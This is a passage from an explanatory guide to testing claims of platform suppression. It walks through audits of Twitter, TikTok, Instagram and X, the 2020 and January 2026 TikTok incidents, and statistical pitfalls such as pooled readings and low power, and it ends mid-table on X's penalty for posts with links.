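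### Checking real accounts on Twitter

Investigators can test far more accounts if they control only the observer. For *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020), Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan ran automated checks on more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020. They looked for search-suggestion bans, search bans and ghost bans, and counted an account as banned if it had any of the three.

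The researchers started from four kinds of account and followed their replies and retweets to other users, so the percentages describe the networks around each kind of account. They don't mean, for example, that Twitter had banned 0.5 percent of French deputies.

| Starting accounts | Average share of the network that was banned |
|---|---|
| Members of the French National Assembly | 0.50% |
| Celebrities | 0.74% |
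| Accounts listed as bots | 1.97% |
| Randomly chosen accounts | 2.34% |

Twitter had blamed some such restrictions on bugs. The researchers tested whether a bug that hit users at random could explain the bans, and found it very unlikely. In the networks around randomly chosen accounts, 17 percent of a banned account's contacts were also banned, compared with 2 percent of the contacts of other accounts. But a bug that was not random, such as one that mishandled a particular language, would also produce clusters. So would a working spam filter, because spammers often retweet one another. The study shows that some accounts were hidden and that they were unevenly spread, but it did not examine whether dissidents were more likely to be among them.

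Jaidka, Churina and colleagues came closer to that question in *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* They checked over 25,000 accounts in the United States in six rounds between June 2020 and June 2021, and also looked for replies that Twitter had put behind a "show more" button. About 6.2 percent of the accounts were banned at least once. Repeated checks for more kinds of ban find more banned accounts, so this figure doesn't mean bans had become more common since the French study. Accounts that behaved like bots, tweeted very often or were rude were more likely to be banned, and verified accounts were less likely.

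The researchers also report that hashtags such as #BLM and #Pride triggered bans in 2020 but not in 2021. This matters because five of the six rounds took place in June and July 2020, during the George Floyd protests. However, the researchers observed people who had chosen to use those tags. Active protesters tend to tweet often, and frequent tweeting was itself associated with bans. Matched accounts that tweeted equally often, with only some using #BLM, would have tested the hashtag's effect directly.

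These checks can detect that an account is missing from search, but not that it has a low score in the feed. They have also become harder to run at scale. Efstratiou and colleagues note that Twitter no longer offers researchers the data service that made many studies of its recommendations possible.

### Searching TikTok from fresh accounts

Researchers can also open new accounts on several platforms and search for the same words on each. Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs about China*, did this in July 2024 on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Posing as 16-year-olds in the United States, they searched for "Tibet", "Tiananmen", "Uyghur" and "Xinjiang" and tried to collect the first 300 results for each term on each platform. Some searches returned fewer, so they collected 3,435 results in total. Analysts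 then judged whether each video favoured the Chinese Communist Party's interests, criticised the party, was neutral or was irrelevant.

For all four words, TikTok returned a smaller share of critical videos than either rival. It also returned a larger share of irrelevant videos, except for "Tibet", where YouTube's share was slightly larger (33 percent against 30.9). The share of favourable videos did not differ consistently. Radio Free Asia's *TikTok promotes pro-China bias on Tibet, Taiwan, Uyghurs*, which covered an earlier version of the research, reported that between 61 and 93 percent of TikTok's results were favourable or irrelevant.

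These categories are easy to misread, because the analysts counted idyllic scenes of village life as favourable to the party, whoever made them, and factual news reports about the Tiananmen massacre as neutral. The larger problem is that the researchers controlled the accounts but had no control over what other people uploaded. If TikTok's users upload fewer critical videos about Tibet, its search will return fewer, even if it treats every video alike.

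TikTok made a similar objection to *A Tik Tok ing Timebomb* (2023), an earlier study by the Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), where some of the same researchers work. The study compared the number of posts under various hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. Instagram had about twice as many posts as TikTok on ordinary politics and pop culture, but more than ten times as many on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. TikTok replied that users, not the company, create hashtags, and that the supposedly suppressed content was "widely available", according to NBC News' *TikTok's content on some political subjects aligns with the Chinese government*. The point about hashtags is sound, but people may stop uploading videos on a subject once they learn that nobody sees them.

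Finkelstein and colleagues tried to account for differences between users by comparing likes and comments. On TikTok, critical videos drew nearly four times as many likes and comments as favourable ones, yet the search returned nearly three times as many favourable videos as critical ones. They took this as strong evidence that TikTok suppressed the critical videos, since a platform normally promotes what its users like.

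A neutral search could produce the same numbers if few videos existed. Suppose users had uploaded 75 critical videos with 4,000 likes each and 225 favourable travel videos with 1,000 likes each. A search that returned all 300 would show three times as many favourable videos as critical ones, and four times as many likes per critical video, without demoting anything. This explanation is much weaker if TikTok had thousands of videos to choose from, as it probably did for a word like "Tibet", because a search that favoured popular videos should then have picked more of the critical ones. The study therefore gives good reason for suspicion, but it can't distinguish demotion from an unusual supply of videos.

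A Polish study shows how much results depend on the search term. For *Algorithm Manipulation* (2026), Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek searched TikTok in Polish twice a week from July to October 2025, recording the first 20 results on each of three accounts. Only 1 percent of results for "Xinjiang" were critical of China, compared with 77 percent for "Tiananmen Square massacre". People who call the event a massacre are usually criticising the government, whereas people who mention Xinjiang may be talking about travel. For "re-education camps in China", 89 percent of results were unrelated. This could be deliberate distraction, but TikTok may also have few Polish videos on the subject.

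The researchers suggest that TikTok may tolerate criticism over Tiananmen to look impartial. That is possible, but if both the presence and the absence of criticism count as signs of manipulation, no result could clear the company. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of the many propaganda channels on TikTok. A fairer test would be to upload identical videos to each platform from matched accounts and then search for them.

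### Bots that read the feed

Search tests cover only what people look for. To study what platforms recommend, researchers record the feeds of bots that follow different political accounts. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 bots on X for about seven weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. They divided the bots into four groups of thirty, which followed left-leaning media and politicians, right-leaning ones, a balanced mix, or nobody. The bots collected 9.79 million tweets and never liked or replied to anything, so that their reactions would not alter the feed.

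The researchers wanted to know which strangers X recommended to each group. A chronological feed can't serve as the standard here, because it contains no strangers, so they used the balanced accounts. They counted how often an author appeared per 1,000 tweets, giving more weight to tweets near the top, and calculated:

Amplification = ((exposure in partisan feeds + 1) ÷ (exposure in balanced feeds + 1) − 1) × 100%

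An author with a weighted exposure of 1 in left-leaning feeds and 3 in balanced feeds would score (2 ÷ 4 − 1) × 100, or −50 percent. Both partisan groups saw more from authors on their own side and less from their opponents. The accounts that followed nobody saw right-leaning feeds.

This measure compares audiences, so it can detect a platform that hides a protest from one group, but not one that hides it equally from everyone. If X cut the same author's exposure to 1 in every feed, the score would be zero.

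Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, trained bots in New York, Texas and Georgia by having them watch up to 400 videos that favoured one party. The bots then watched TikTok's recommendations for six days. In 323 usable runs covering about 394,000 videos, Republican-trained bots received about 11.8 percent more recommendations that matched their party than Democratic-trained bots. The Democratic-trained bots received about 7.5 percent more videos that favoured the opposing party.

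Differences in likes, views and followers did not account for the gap. But the researchers classified videos from their English transcripts, which only 23 percent had. They also had to exclude 244 other runs, some because TikTok had shut down the bots. The results can't show whether TikTok boosted one side or demoted the other. Stronger bot detection ended the data collection after 11 November 2024.

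Two people can see the same material in a different order. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) compared the comments that 22 accounts saw under 65 election videos. They used bots to train accounts to look partisan. In a pilot, watching partisan videos alone had not given the accounts a clear political profile, so the bots searched for partisan channels by name. Before the comparison, the researchers kept only the 17 trained accounts whose recommendations had changed as intended, and added five untrained ones.

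TikTok showed all the accounts nearly the same top ten comments, but on more than a quarter of the videos, the order differed noticeably more between political groups than within them. An activist checking whether TikTok has removed critical comments would find them all present, even if some readers have to scroll past several others to reach them. Yan and Wu did not find that people generally see their own side's comments first, although right-leaning comments tended to rank higher for right-leaning accounts on some videos.

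### Why repeated audits disagree

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier TikTok audits. One team's code was incomplete, and another's was no longer online. TikTok banned five of their bots during the study and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned bots so fast that the researchers had to give up.

The most troubling problem appeared when the researchers used European privacy law to request the bots' data from TikTok. The records included almost every video the bots had watched but, for most accounts, not their likes and follows. Ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website had the same gap. A researcher could therefore conclude that liking protest videos has no effect on the feed, even though TikTok had never registered the likes.

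The results had changed as well. An audit published in 2022 found that following an account influenced recommendations most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found in early 2025 that watch time had the most influence. Feeds had also become more varied. The feeds of identical bots had an average hashtag similarity of 35 percent in the earlier audit but only about 10 percent in the new one. An activist who compares feeds with a friend can therefore expect large differences even if TikTok treats both accounts identically.

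Political findings can go out of date just as quickly. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, using a language model to decide which videos each should watch and like. TikTok banned none of the accounts. On US politics, recommendations drifted towards left-leaning videos, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found the opposite skew in 2024. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues suggest that events in the US may explain the difference. The methods also differed, so the two audits don't prove that TikTok changed its algorithm. Still, a finding from one election is weak evidence about a protest a year later.

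### Feeds from real users

Donated data can make up for the artificial behaviour of bots. In Europe, people can request their viewing history from a platform and give a copy to researchers. These histories reflect years of varied interests that a week-old bot can't imitate. Yan and Wu cite a study of 347 TikTok users who donated their data this way. It found that feeds became more uniform as people followed accounts and liked videos.

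A protest group that suspects a platform of demoting its videos could ask followers to donate their viewing histories, then count how many donors saw each video. If 120 of 200 donors saw its concert announcement but only 30 saw its call to march, the group would have a specific loss of reach to investigate. The histories alone would not explain the loss, since the two videos may have differed in length, timing or appeal, and people who agree to donate may not be typical followers. The group could then have controlled accounts post matched versions of the two videos. It would also need to protect the donors, because a hostile government would want a record of who watched a call to protest.

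## Telling an outage from suppression: before-and-after tests

Controlled accounts take days or weeks to set up, and by then a sudden fall in views may be over. An investigator can instead use posts that people had already published. A before-and-after test compares the reach of protest posts before and after a particular date, then does the same for posts on subjects the platform has no reason to suppress, such as recipes. If recipe posts lose as much reach as protest posts at the same hour and recover as quickly, a fault is the more likely explanation. If protest posts fall further or stay down longer, there is more reason to suspect suppression.

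Economists call this approach difference-in-differences. A simple version divides one change by the other:

Relative change = (protest views after ÷ protest views before) ÷ (other views after ÷ other views before)

In this hypothetical example, the figures are median views per post, 24 hours after posting:

| | Before | During an outage | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest posts | 2,000 | 300 | 1,200 |
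| Recipe posts | 5,000 | 750 | 4,900 |
| Relative change | | 1.00 | 0.61 |

On the day of the outage, protest and recipe posts both lose 85 percent of their views, so the protest content did not cause the drop. A week later, recipe posts have recovered, but protest posts get 39 percent fewer views than they would if they had followed the same trend as recipe posts.

The investigator should take the date from outside evidence, such as a company announcement, before looking at the view counts. Someone who starts with the biggest drop in a jagged graph can usually find a suspicious event near it. The method also assumes that interest in the two subjects would have moved alike if nothing had happened. Interest in a protest can surge and fade within days, while interest in recipes changes slowly, so it helps to repeat the calculation for ordinary dates. If the result often falls to 0.6 in uneventful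 weeks, a result of 0.61 is weak evidence that anything unusual happened.

### TikTok's zero view counts in 2020

At the end of May 2020, days after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, TikTok users who tried to add #BlackLivesMatter or #GeorgeFloyd to a new video saw a count of zero views beside the hashtags. Many concluded that TikTok had blocked the hashtags. The company told Refinery29 (2020) that the problem affected only the screen people see before uploading. *FACT CHECK* (Sylvester, 2020) reported that the same fault affected hashtags such as #cat and #hello, and that TikTok fixed it on 29 May.

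The view count for cat videos is a useful comparison, because someone trying to silence a protest has no reason to hide it. Users could still find and watch videos with the protest hashtags. Two TikTok executives wrote in *A message to our Black community* (Pappas and Chikumbu, 2020) that these videos had received well over 2 billion views. That total rules out a complete block, but it isn't evidence against demotion, because nobody knows how many views the videos would otherwise have had.

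The display fault does not explain everything that happened that week. DFRLab's *Popular hashtag hidden from TikTok during anti-police protests in the United States* (2020) found that on the evening of 28 May, a search for #acab, short for "all cops are bastards", returned nothing in the app or on the website. Searches for #GeorgeFloyd and #BlackLivesMatter worked. #acab was back by 11:40 the next morning. TikTok had said the fault did not affect how people discovered videos, so by the company's account, something else had removed #acab from search.

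A swearing filter is one possible cause, which DFRLab tested by searching for similar terms. #fuckthepolice had no page, but #fuckthepaper did. This makes a simple ban on the swear word unlikely, though a badly maintained list of banned terms could produce the same result. DFRLab found no evidence of the cause. A journalist who had heard only about the cats might have dismissed the #acab complaint as well, even though it concerned a different part of the app and a much narrower set of words.

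### January 2026: three events in four days

On 22 January 2026, a joint venture controlled by American investors took over TikTok's US service, as a filing by TikTok (2026) confirms. The investors include Oracle, a cloud computing company led by Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. On 24 January, Border Patrol agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, according to Mimeta (2026). Early the next morning, TikTok's US service broke down.

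That day, users began reporting that videos mentioning "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement), "Epstein", "Israel" or "Trump" still had zero views hours after posting, even on accounts with large followings (NOTUS, *Democrats Are Taking Claims of Anti-Trump Censorship on TikTok Seriously*). Scott Wiener, a California state senator, said this happened to his video about a bill to let people sue ICE agents (The Deep Dive, 2026). Other users couldn't upload videos about ICE at all.

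TikTok blamed a power failure at a US data centre. The company said the resulting bugs could make creators see zero views even when people had watched their videos, according to the Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026). If so, a count of zero was no evidence that a video had lost its audience. An activist could have tested the view counter by asking a few friends to watch the video and seeing whether the number changed.

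The outage explains some complaints less well. The Deep Dive reported that a freelance writer told followers that two of three videos posted the day after the takeover were labelled "ineligible for recommendation". A power failure wouldn't obviously cause TikTok to apply that label. But TikTok also labelled videos before the takeover, and three videos from one person can't show whether it had started to do so more often.

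### What the analysis found

In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), Benjamin Guinaudeau, Margaret Roberts (the political scientist who studied friction in China) and six other researchers tested the claims. They tracked public posts containing "ice", "alex pretti" or "renee good", the name of a woman an ICE agent had killed earlier that month. For comparison, they tracked "trump", "epstein" and two nonpolitical terms, "recipe" and "oscar". The data covered more than 100,000 videos, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

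The number of new posts barely changed on 22 January. It dropped to almost zero for every keyword on 25 January, at about the time of the reported outage, and posts about ICE, Pretti and Good recovered within about 24 hours. Total views also fell sharply for both political and non-political subjects, then began to recover. The researchers concluded that the outage was the more likely explanation. Independent evidence supported this, as a severe winter storm was cutting off power across the region where Oracle has three data centres.

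This is strong evidence against the broadest accusation, that the new owners had blocked posts about ICE or the shootings, because a political filter would not have stopped people from posting recipes. However, the researchers list several kinds of demotion that their test could have missed.

The researchers did not separate posts by stance, so a video that praised ICE counted the same as one that condemned it. Suppose critical videos supply 60 percent of the views for "ice", and TikTok cuts their reach by a quarter. Total views for the keyword fall by 15 percent. If views of supportive videos rise by 37.5 percent at the same time, the total does not change. The researchers mention this kind of offset as a possibility. It could happen without a deliberate plan to promote supportive videos, because the next post in line for someone interested in ICE may well be another video about ICE.

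The researchers would also have missed small-scale demotion. If TikTok halved the reach of videos that supplied 5 percent of a topic's views, the total would fall by 2.5 percent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. Their keywords might not have covered every affected subject, and they could not study private posts or messages.

Total views are also a weak measure of demotion because they depend on how many videos people post. A thousand videos with 1,000 views each produce the same total as 2,000 videos with 500 views each. People post more after a shocking killing, which could hide a fall in views per video. The keyword "alex pretti" also had almost no history before the outage, since he had died only the day before. The analysis is therefore more convincing about uploads than about recommendations.

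### The blocked messages and California's inquiry

On 26 January, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of whether TikTok was breaking state law by censoring criticism of Trump. His office said it had independently confirmed cases of suppression. It told Politico that it had tested this by trying to send a direct message containing the word "Epstein", which TikTok blocked with a warning about its guidelines, according to Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts*.

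TikTok did block some private messages containing "Epstein", but testing whether it had targeted that word required sending an unrelated word as well. During the outage, TikTok's messaging system also rejected many other single-word messages, according to tests described in The Express Tribune's *Is TikTok DM blocking word Epstein in US?* (2026). NPR found that some users could send "Epstein" while others could not, according to OPB's *TikTok is investigating why some users can’t write ‘Epstein’ in messages* (2026). Both results suggest a fault in the message filter, although a company can also apply a new rule to only some of its users. In either case, a blocked private message is poor evidence that TikTok demoted public videos.

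California appears to have published no findings or other outcome from its TikTok inquiry. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026) listed it as "under deliberation" at the end of January. Techdirt's *Hey Gavin Newsom! Investigating TikTok’s Moderation Is Just As Unconstitutional* objected to the inquiry on legal grounds, comparing it to laws in Texas and Florida that tried to control how platforms moderate political speech. The announcement alone should therefore not count as evidence for either side.

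### What a false accusation costs

Guinaudeau, Roberts and their colleagues argue that false accusations can encourage real misconduct. If the public will accuse a company of favouring the government whatever it does, the company loses less by actually favouring the government. They call this the "Suspect's Dividend".

Suppose users accuse a platform of censorship 90 percent of the time when it demotes dissent and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. Treating dissent fairly then cuts the risk of an accusation by 80 percentage points. If users accuse it 80 percent of the time even when it doesn't demote dissent, fair treatment cuts the risk by only 10 points. The 2020 fault shows how an innocent company can face some of the same consequences as a guilty one. *TikTok apologizes after being accused of censoring black users* (Banjo, 2020) reports that TikTok denied censoring anyone but still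 apologised and promised $4 million in donations.

This is an argument about incentives, and the researchers did not test whether companies behave this way. The loss of users may also be too small to influence a company much. Daily uninstalls of TikTok rose by 130 percent around the takeover compared with the previous 30 days, but the number of daily users still grew by 2 percent, the Associated Press reported. Unproven complaints can also be valuable. Complaints about Palestinian posts in 2021 led to the BSR study, which found faults and unfair penalties that outsiders could not have confirmed. The argument is a good reason to report exactly what happened ("my video has shown zero views for six hours") and leave the motive open, but not to keep quiet.

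### After the takeover

The January analysis covers only the first week under the new owners, who plan to retrain the recommendation algorithm on Americans' data. In February, TikTok said it had not changed the algorithm since the takeover. Guinaudeau told NPR that outsiders couldn't verify such statements and that researchers would notice only a massive change, such as the disappearance of all political content.

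No published study appears to compare TikTok's US recommendations before and after retraining, and the company does not seem to have confirmed that the retraining is finished. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), which used data from April, compares opposing political sides rather than the old and new algorithms.

Complaints have continued. In Talking Points Memo's *TikTok Doesn’t Want Us To Talk About the News* (2026), the journalist Hunter Walker wrote that TikTok had quickly removed a video about Mussolini's great-grandson and restored it after a press inquiry. This is good evidence of a moderation mistake. But it concerns removal, and Walker began posting such videos regularly only in May, so his account has no earlier record to show that TikTok had become stricter.

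Retraining will be harder to test than an outage. A company can introduce a new model to a few users at a time, and the model can keep changing with further training. Without a sharp break on a known date, an investigator has to separate a small change in ranking from months of changing public interest.

### A slower change on Instagram

*Instagram Shadowbans* (Shao, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Chicago, shows how difficult that is. Shao examined Instagram's limit on recommending political content, which Meta announced in February 2024. Shao collected 163,179 posts that 312 accounts published between January 2023 and March 2025. The accounts fell into 14 groups, including accounts about cats and cooking, politicians from each US party, and pro-Palestinian and Zionist accounts.

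For each group with enough posts, Shao trained a neural network on posts from before the policy. It learned to predict a post's likes from recent captions, the time of posting and the performance of the author's previous 14 posts. Shao then used it to predict likes for posts published after the policy began, and made two comparisons:

| Average likes after the policy | The network's predictions | Shao's interpretation |
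|---|---|---|
| Rose | Too high | Possible demotion |
| Fell | Too low | Possible promotion |
| Rose | Too low | Probably a change in popularity |
| Fell | Too high | Probably a change in popularity |

After February 2024, politicians from both parties showed the pattern for possible demotion, as expected from the announced policy. Pro-Palestinian accounts showed it too, but only when the training data included at least a week of posts from after 7 October 2023. Zionist accounts, which also became much more popular after that date, got more likes than the network predicted.

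A fading surge of interest could produce the pro-Palestinian result without any demotion. Suppose a group's posts average 100 likes before a war, 1,000 in its first weeks and 400 the following spring. If a tenth of the training posts come from the surge and the rest from before the war, the training average is 190, so the spring posts are above it. But a network trained on the surge may predict 600 likes for those posts, and the test would then suggest demotion when people had only lost some interest. This would also explain why the result appeared only after Shao added wartime posts to the training data. Interest in the Zionist accounts may have faded less because they kept posting at a steady rate, while the pro-Palestinian accounts, especially the busiest, began to post less.

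Shao concludes that demotion may have begun as soon as a week after 7 October, but the test can't show when it began, because in every version the later posts come from after the February 2024 announcement. Adding a week of October posts to the training data changes what the network learns but not the period being tested.

Shao also ran a control test, comparing February to July 2023 with August to November 2023, when Instagram had announced no such policy. The Democratic politicians still showed the pattern that suggests possible demotion. The later period was eventful, since it includes 7 October. But if the pattern can appear without a new policy, its appearance in 2024 is weaker evidence that the policy caused it.

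The test also measures likes rather than reach, and the number of posts makes its results look more certain than they are. Likes on one account's posts tend to rise and fall together, so the analysis should treat something closer to the account than the post as one independent observation. The comparison between the two sides of the conflict uses 25 pro-Palestinian accounts and 21 Zionist ones.

Shao calls the work a proof of concept, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that. The result for politicians is plausible mainly because Meta had announced the policy. The result for pro-Palestinian posts justifies a better test but doesn't establish that Instagram demoted them. Since Instagram let users turn the political limit off, researchers could have randomly assigned volunteers to leave it on or turn it off, then compared how many political posts by strangers each group saw.

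### What to do in the next incident

When views of protest posts suddenly collapse, an investigator can work through these steps:

1. Identify what has failed. Check separately whether people can upload the post, find it in search and watch it. Ask several people to watch a post that shows zero views. If the number stays at zero, the counter is broken and is useless as a measure of reach.
2. Save view counts every hour, with screenshots of any labels or error messages. List the dates of outages, policy changes and major news events from other sources.
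3. Choose comparison posts from the same period. Include an unrelated subject, another big news story and posts that take the opposite side on the protest. For a blocked word, try several harmless words from the same account.
4. Compare views per post at the same age, and repeat the calculation for several ordinary dates to see how much the result normally varies.
5. Measure again once the service has recovered. If every group falls and recovers together, treat the fault as the likely cause. If protest posts remain well behind both the other news story and the opposing side, test the suspected lever with matched accounts.
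6. Ask the platform about that lever by name, and publish the size of the gap along with the comparison used to find it. Accuse the company of intending the gap only if there is separate evidence, such as a written rule or an internal message.

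## Comparing the reach of opposing political sides

A before-and-after test needs a date on which something changed. Many accusations don't include one, because users believe that a platform always gives one side of a dispute less reach than the other. TikTok and X show view counts to everyone, so anyone can test this by comparing the counts for both sides, but a common mistake can make a meaningless gap look almost certainly real.

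### Half a million readings from 67 accounts

In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, published in July 2026, Hazem Ibrahim and Tewoflos Girmay deliberately made that mistake and then corrected it. They chose 67 accounts that had taken sides on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine. From 3 to 28 April, their software recorded each recent video's view count every hour, collecting 556,946 readings of 2,753 videos. They used votes from three language models to identify 940 videos about these topics, and measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

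The first analysis pooled the hourly readings and compared them between the two sides. For Israel and Palestine, the pro-Israel side had greater reach, with a p-value of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷. A p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least this large by chance if the two sides did not really differ. Researchers customarily treat anything under 0.05 as worth attention, and this value has 146 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

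Next, they compared the accounts using one number for each, the typical peak reach of its videos on the topic. The p-value rose to 0.81, so chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about four times in five.

Cliff's delta measures the size of the gap. It compares every account on one side with every account on the other, and equals the share of pairs in which the first side's account has more reach minus the share in which the second side's does. It ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means that neither side tends to have more reach. The 13 pro-Israel and 12 pro-Palestinian accounts make 156 pairs. The delta was 0.06, so the pro-Israel account had more reach in about 83 pairs and the pro-Palestinian account in about 73.

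The other topics gave similar results. A positive delta means more reach for the side that supports immigration enforcement, Trump or Israel.

| Topic | Accounts on each side | Delta | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration enforcement | 6 and 5 | 0.07 | −0.67 to 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Trump | 17 and 14 | 0.08 | −0.34 to 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Israel and Palestine | 13 and 12 | 0.06 | −0.41 to 0.51 | 0.81 |

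### Why more readings add so little

The two analyses disagree because they use different units of analysis, or what counts as one independent observation. A video with 40,000 views at noon may have 40,100 at one o'clock, and the second reading adds almost no information. Similarly, asking 25 people the same question every hour for a month doesn't produce a poll of thousands.

Statisticians correct for such repetition with the design effect, which is the factor by which the raw count overstates the amount of information:

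Design effect = 1 + (readings per video − 1) × correlation between readings of the same video

The 940 videos on the three topics had 173,050 readings, or about 184 each, and the correlation was 0.98:

1 + 183 × 0.98 ≈ 180

173,050 ÷ 180 ≈ 960

All those readings therefore carry about as much information as 960 independent videos, only slightly more than the number of videos the researchers had.

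Even 960 overstates the number of independent videos, because videos from one account share an author, an audience and a style. The 25 accounts in the Israel/Palestine comparison posted 406 of the videos, or about 16 each. If the correlation between videos from the same account were 0.5 (an invented figure), the design effect would be 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, and the 406 videos would provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

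Ibrahim and Girmay checked both methods by randomly shuffling the side labels among the accounts 3,000 times, which removed any real effect of opinion. A sound test should raise a false alarm in about 5 percent of these shuffles. The account-level test did so in about 4 percent and the pooled test in 95 percent. Pooling hourly readings can therefore make almost any group of accounts appear suppressed, such as those whose names begin with a vowel.

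Published research can contain a milder form of the same error. Ibrahim and Girmay criticise a journal article for comparing 318 TikTok videos from May 2021 as if they were independent, although the accounts on one side had about ten times as many followers on average.

### Differences between the sides

Counting accounts correctly does not make the two sides comparable, because the Israel/Palestine accounts differed in three ways that could produce a gap in reach without any demotion.

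One difference was that the median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one. Dividing views by followers is supposed to correct for this, but TikTok shows most videos to people who don't follow the author, and on this topic larger accounts got hardly any more views. If two accounts get the same number of views but one has 3.6 times as many followers, the larger account's views per follower are 72 percent lower.

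The two sides' videos also differed in age when the software first recorded them. The typical pro-Israel video had been up for 128 hours, and the typical pro-Palestinian video for less than an hour. The pooled comparison was therefore between videos that had been gathering views for days and videos that had just been posted.

Finally, the pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic and the pro-Israel accounts almost never did, so a gap in reach could reflect the size or habits of the Arabic-speaking audience. When the researchers compared only English-language videos, the delta was −0.21, slightly in favour of the pro-Palestinian accounts, with a p-value of 0.42.

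The choice of average can also reverse a result. For *Updating our Israel/Gaza analysis 2 Years On*, Radway and Edelson collected a week of TikTok videos with hashtags from each side in September 2025. The mean was about 11,500 views for pro-Palestinian videos and 2,400 for pro-Israel ones, but the pro-Palestinian median was slightly lower, at 472 views compared with 565. A few very popular videos had raised the pro-Palestinian mean. Activists on either side could accurately quote one comparison and leave out the other.

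Ibrahim and Girmay tried 24 defensible versions of their analysis, varying the unit, the measure and the languages included. Nineteen gave statistically significant results, but those results did not all favour the same side. The researchers had fixed their main tests in writing before running any, to avoid choosing a convenient version afterwards.

### What the TikTok study could have missed

Ibrahim and Girmay concluded there was no evidence of moderate or large suppression on any of the three topics. That is a fair reading of the Trump and Israel/Palestine results, but "moderate" is a broad term here, since the confidence intervals exclude only deltas above about 0.5 in favour of Trump's or Israel's supporters.

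A platform could halve the views of every account on one side and still fall under that limit. Suppose reach per follower follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of accounts within a factor of three of the typical one. Halving one side's views would then produce a delta of only about 0.34, which a test with 13 accounts on one side and 12 on the other would detect about a third of the time.

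Researchers call this chance of detecting a real effect statistical power. On the same assumptions, a test needs about 40 accounts on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving, and about 240 to have the same chance of detecting a 25 percent cut. A 25 percent cut can still do serious damage to a post that spreads by sharing. The researchers calculated that their own test had a 63 to 70 percent chance of detecting even a delta of 0.5.

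Immigration enforcement, the topic closest to street protest, had the weakest data. Only 11 accounts posted relevant videos, 21 in total. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about the January 2026 complaints over ICE videos.

In a second analysis, the researchers compared individual videos, adjusting for followers, video age, and the similarity of videos from the same account. Pro-Trump videos had about 2.3 times as many views as comparable anti-Trump videos, and pro-Israel videos had about 1.6 times as many as pro-Palestinian ones. Neither gap was statistically significant. For Israel and Palestine, the confidence interval ran from 55 percent fewer views for the pro-Israel side to more than five times as many. With this much uncertainty, the results are poor evidence of suppression and fall far short of showing equal treatment.

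This design would miss some kinds of demotion even with thousands of accounts. If TikTok demoted all political videos equally, both sides would lose reach and the gap between them would stay at zero. Detecting that would require a third group of accounts that post about nonpolitical topics.

Comparing accounts by their median views could also miss the demotion of single posts. Suppose an organiser's five videos would normally get 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 5,000 views, and the last is a call to march. If the platform cuts that video to 50 views, the median falls only from 1,100 to 1,000, even though the most important video has lost 99 percent of its audience.

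TikTok's public counts also combine viewers from every country. If Americans supply 30 percent of a video's views and TikTok halves its reach in the United States alone, the public count drops by only 15 percent. Long-lasting demotion is even harder to see, because an account that strangers never come across gains fewer followers, so its views per follower may look normal. The researchers found the accounts they studied by searching Google for prominent voices, so they probably missed people whom demotion had kept from becoming prominent.

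### More likes per view

The one clear difference Ibrahim and Girmay found was that videos opposing Trump or supporting Palestinians got more likes, shares and saves per view than videos from the other side (deltas of 0.51 and 0.64). They took this as a sign that the audiences for these videos were more engaged. The result also showed that their test could detect a gap of this size.

However, demotion can raise engagement per view. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 followers and 9,000 strangers watch a protest video, and 10 percent of the followers and 2 percent of the strangers like it. That makes 280 likes from 10,000 views, or 2.8 percent. If the platform stops recommending the video, only the followers see it, and it gets 100 likes from 1,000 views. The rate rises to 10 percent even though the audience shrinks by 90 percent.

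The opposition's videos attracted more likes and shares than the other side's but had about the same reach, although a ranking system that rewards likes and shares should have given them more. That could mean that something was holding them back, or that the extra likes came from loyal followers and did not predict how strangers would react. Ibrahim and Girmay acknowledge that high engagement doesn't rule out suppression. Counts of views from followers and non-followers would help distinguish these explanations, but TikTok shows them only to the account's owner.

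### The penalty on links

Researchers have far more data from X. Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing The Secret Power*, a study later published at the NDSS 2026 security conference, analysed posts about military aid to Ukraine from late 2022 and early 2023, and posts about the 2024 US election. After removing replies and reposts, they had about 1.8 million posts from the first debate and 7.2 million from the second. They adjusted for an author's popularity with what they call a p-score, which is unrelated to a p-value:

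p-score = views of the post ÷ followers of its author

The median score depended heavily on whether the post contained a link:

| The post contains | Ukraine war | US election |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0.246 | 0.056 |
| A link to another social platform | 0.150 | 0.024 |
| A link to other content on X | 0.097 | 0.029 |
| A link to an unclassified website | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| A link to a news outlet | 0.033 | 0.012 |

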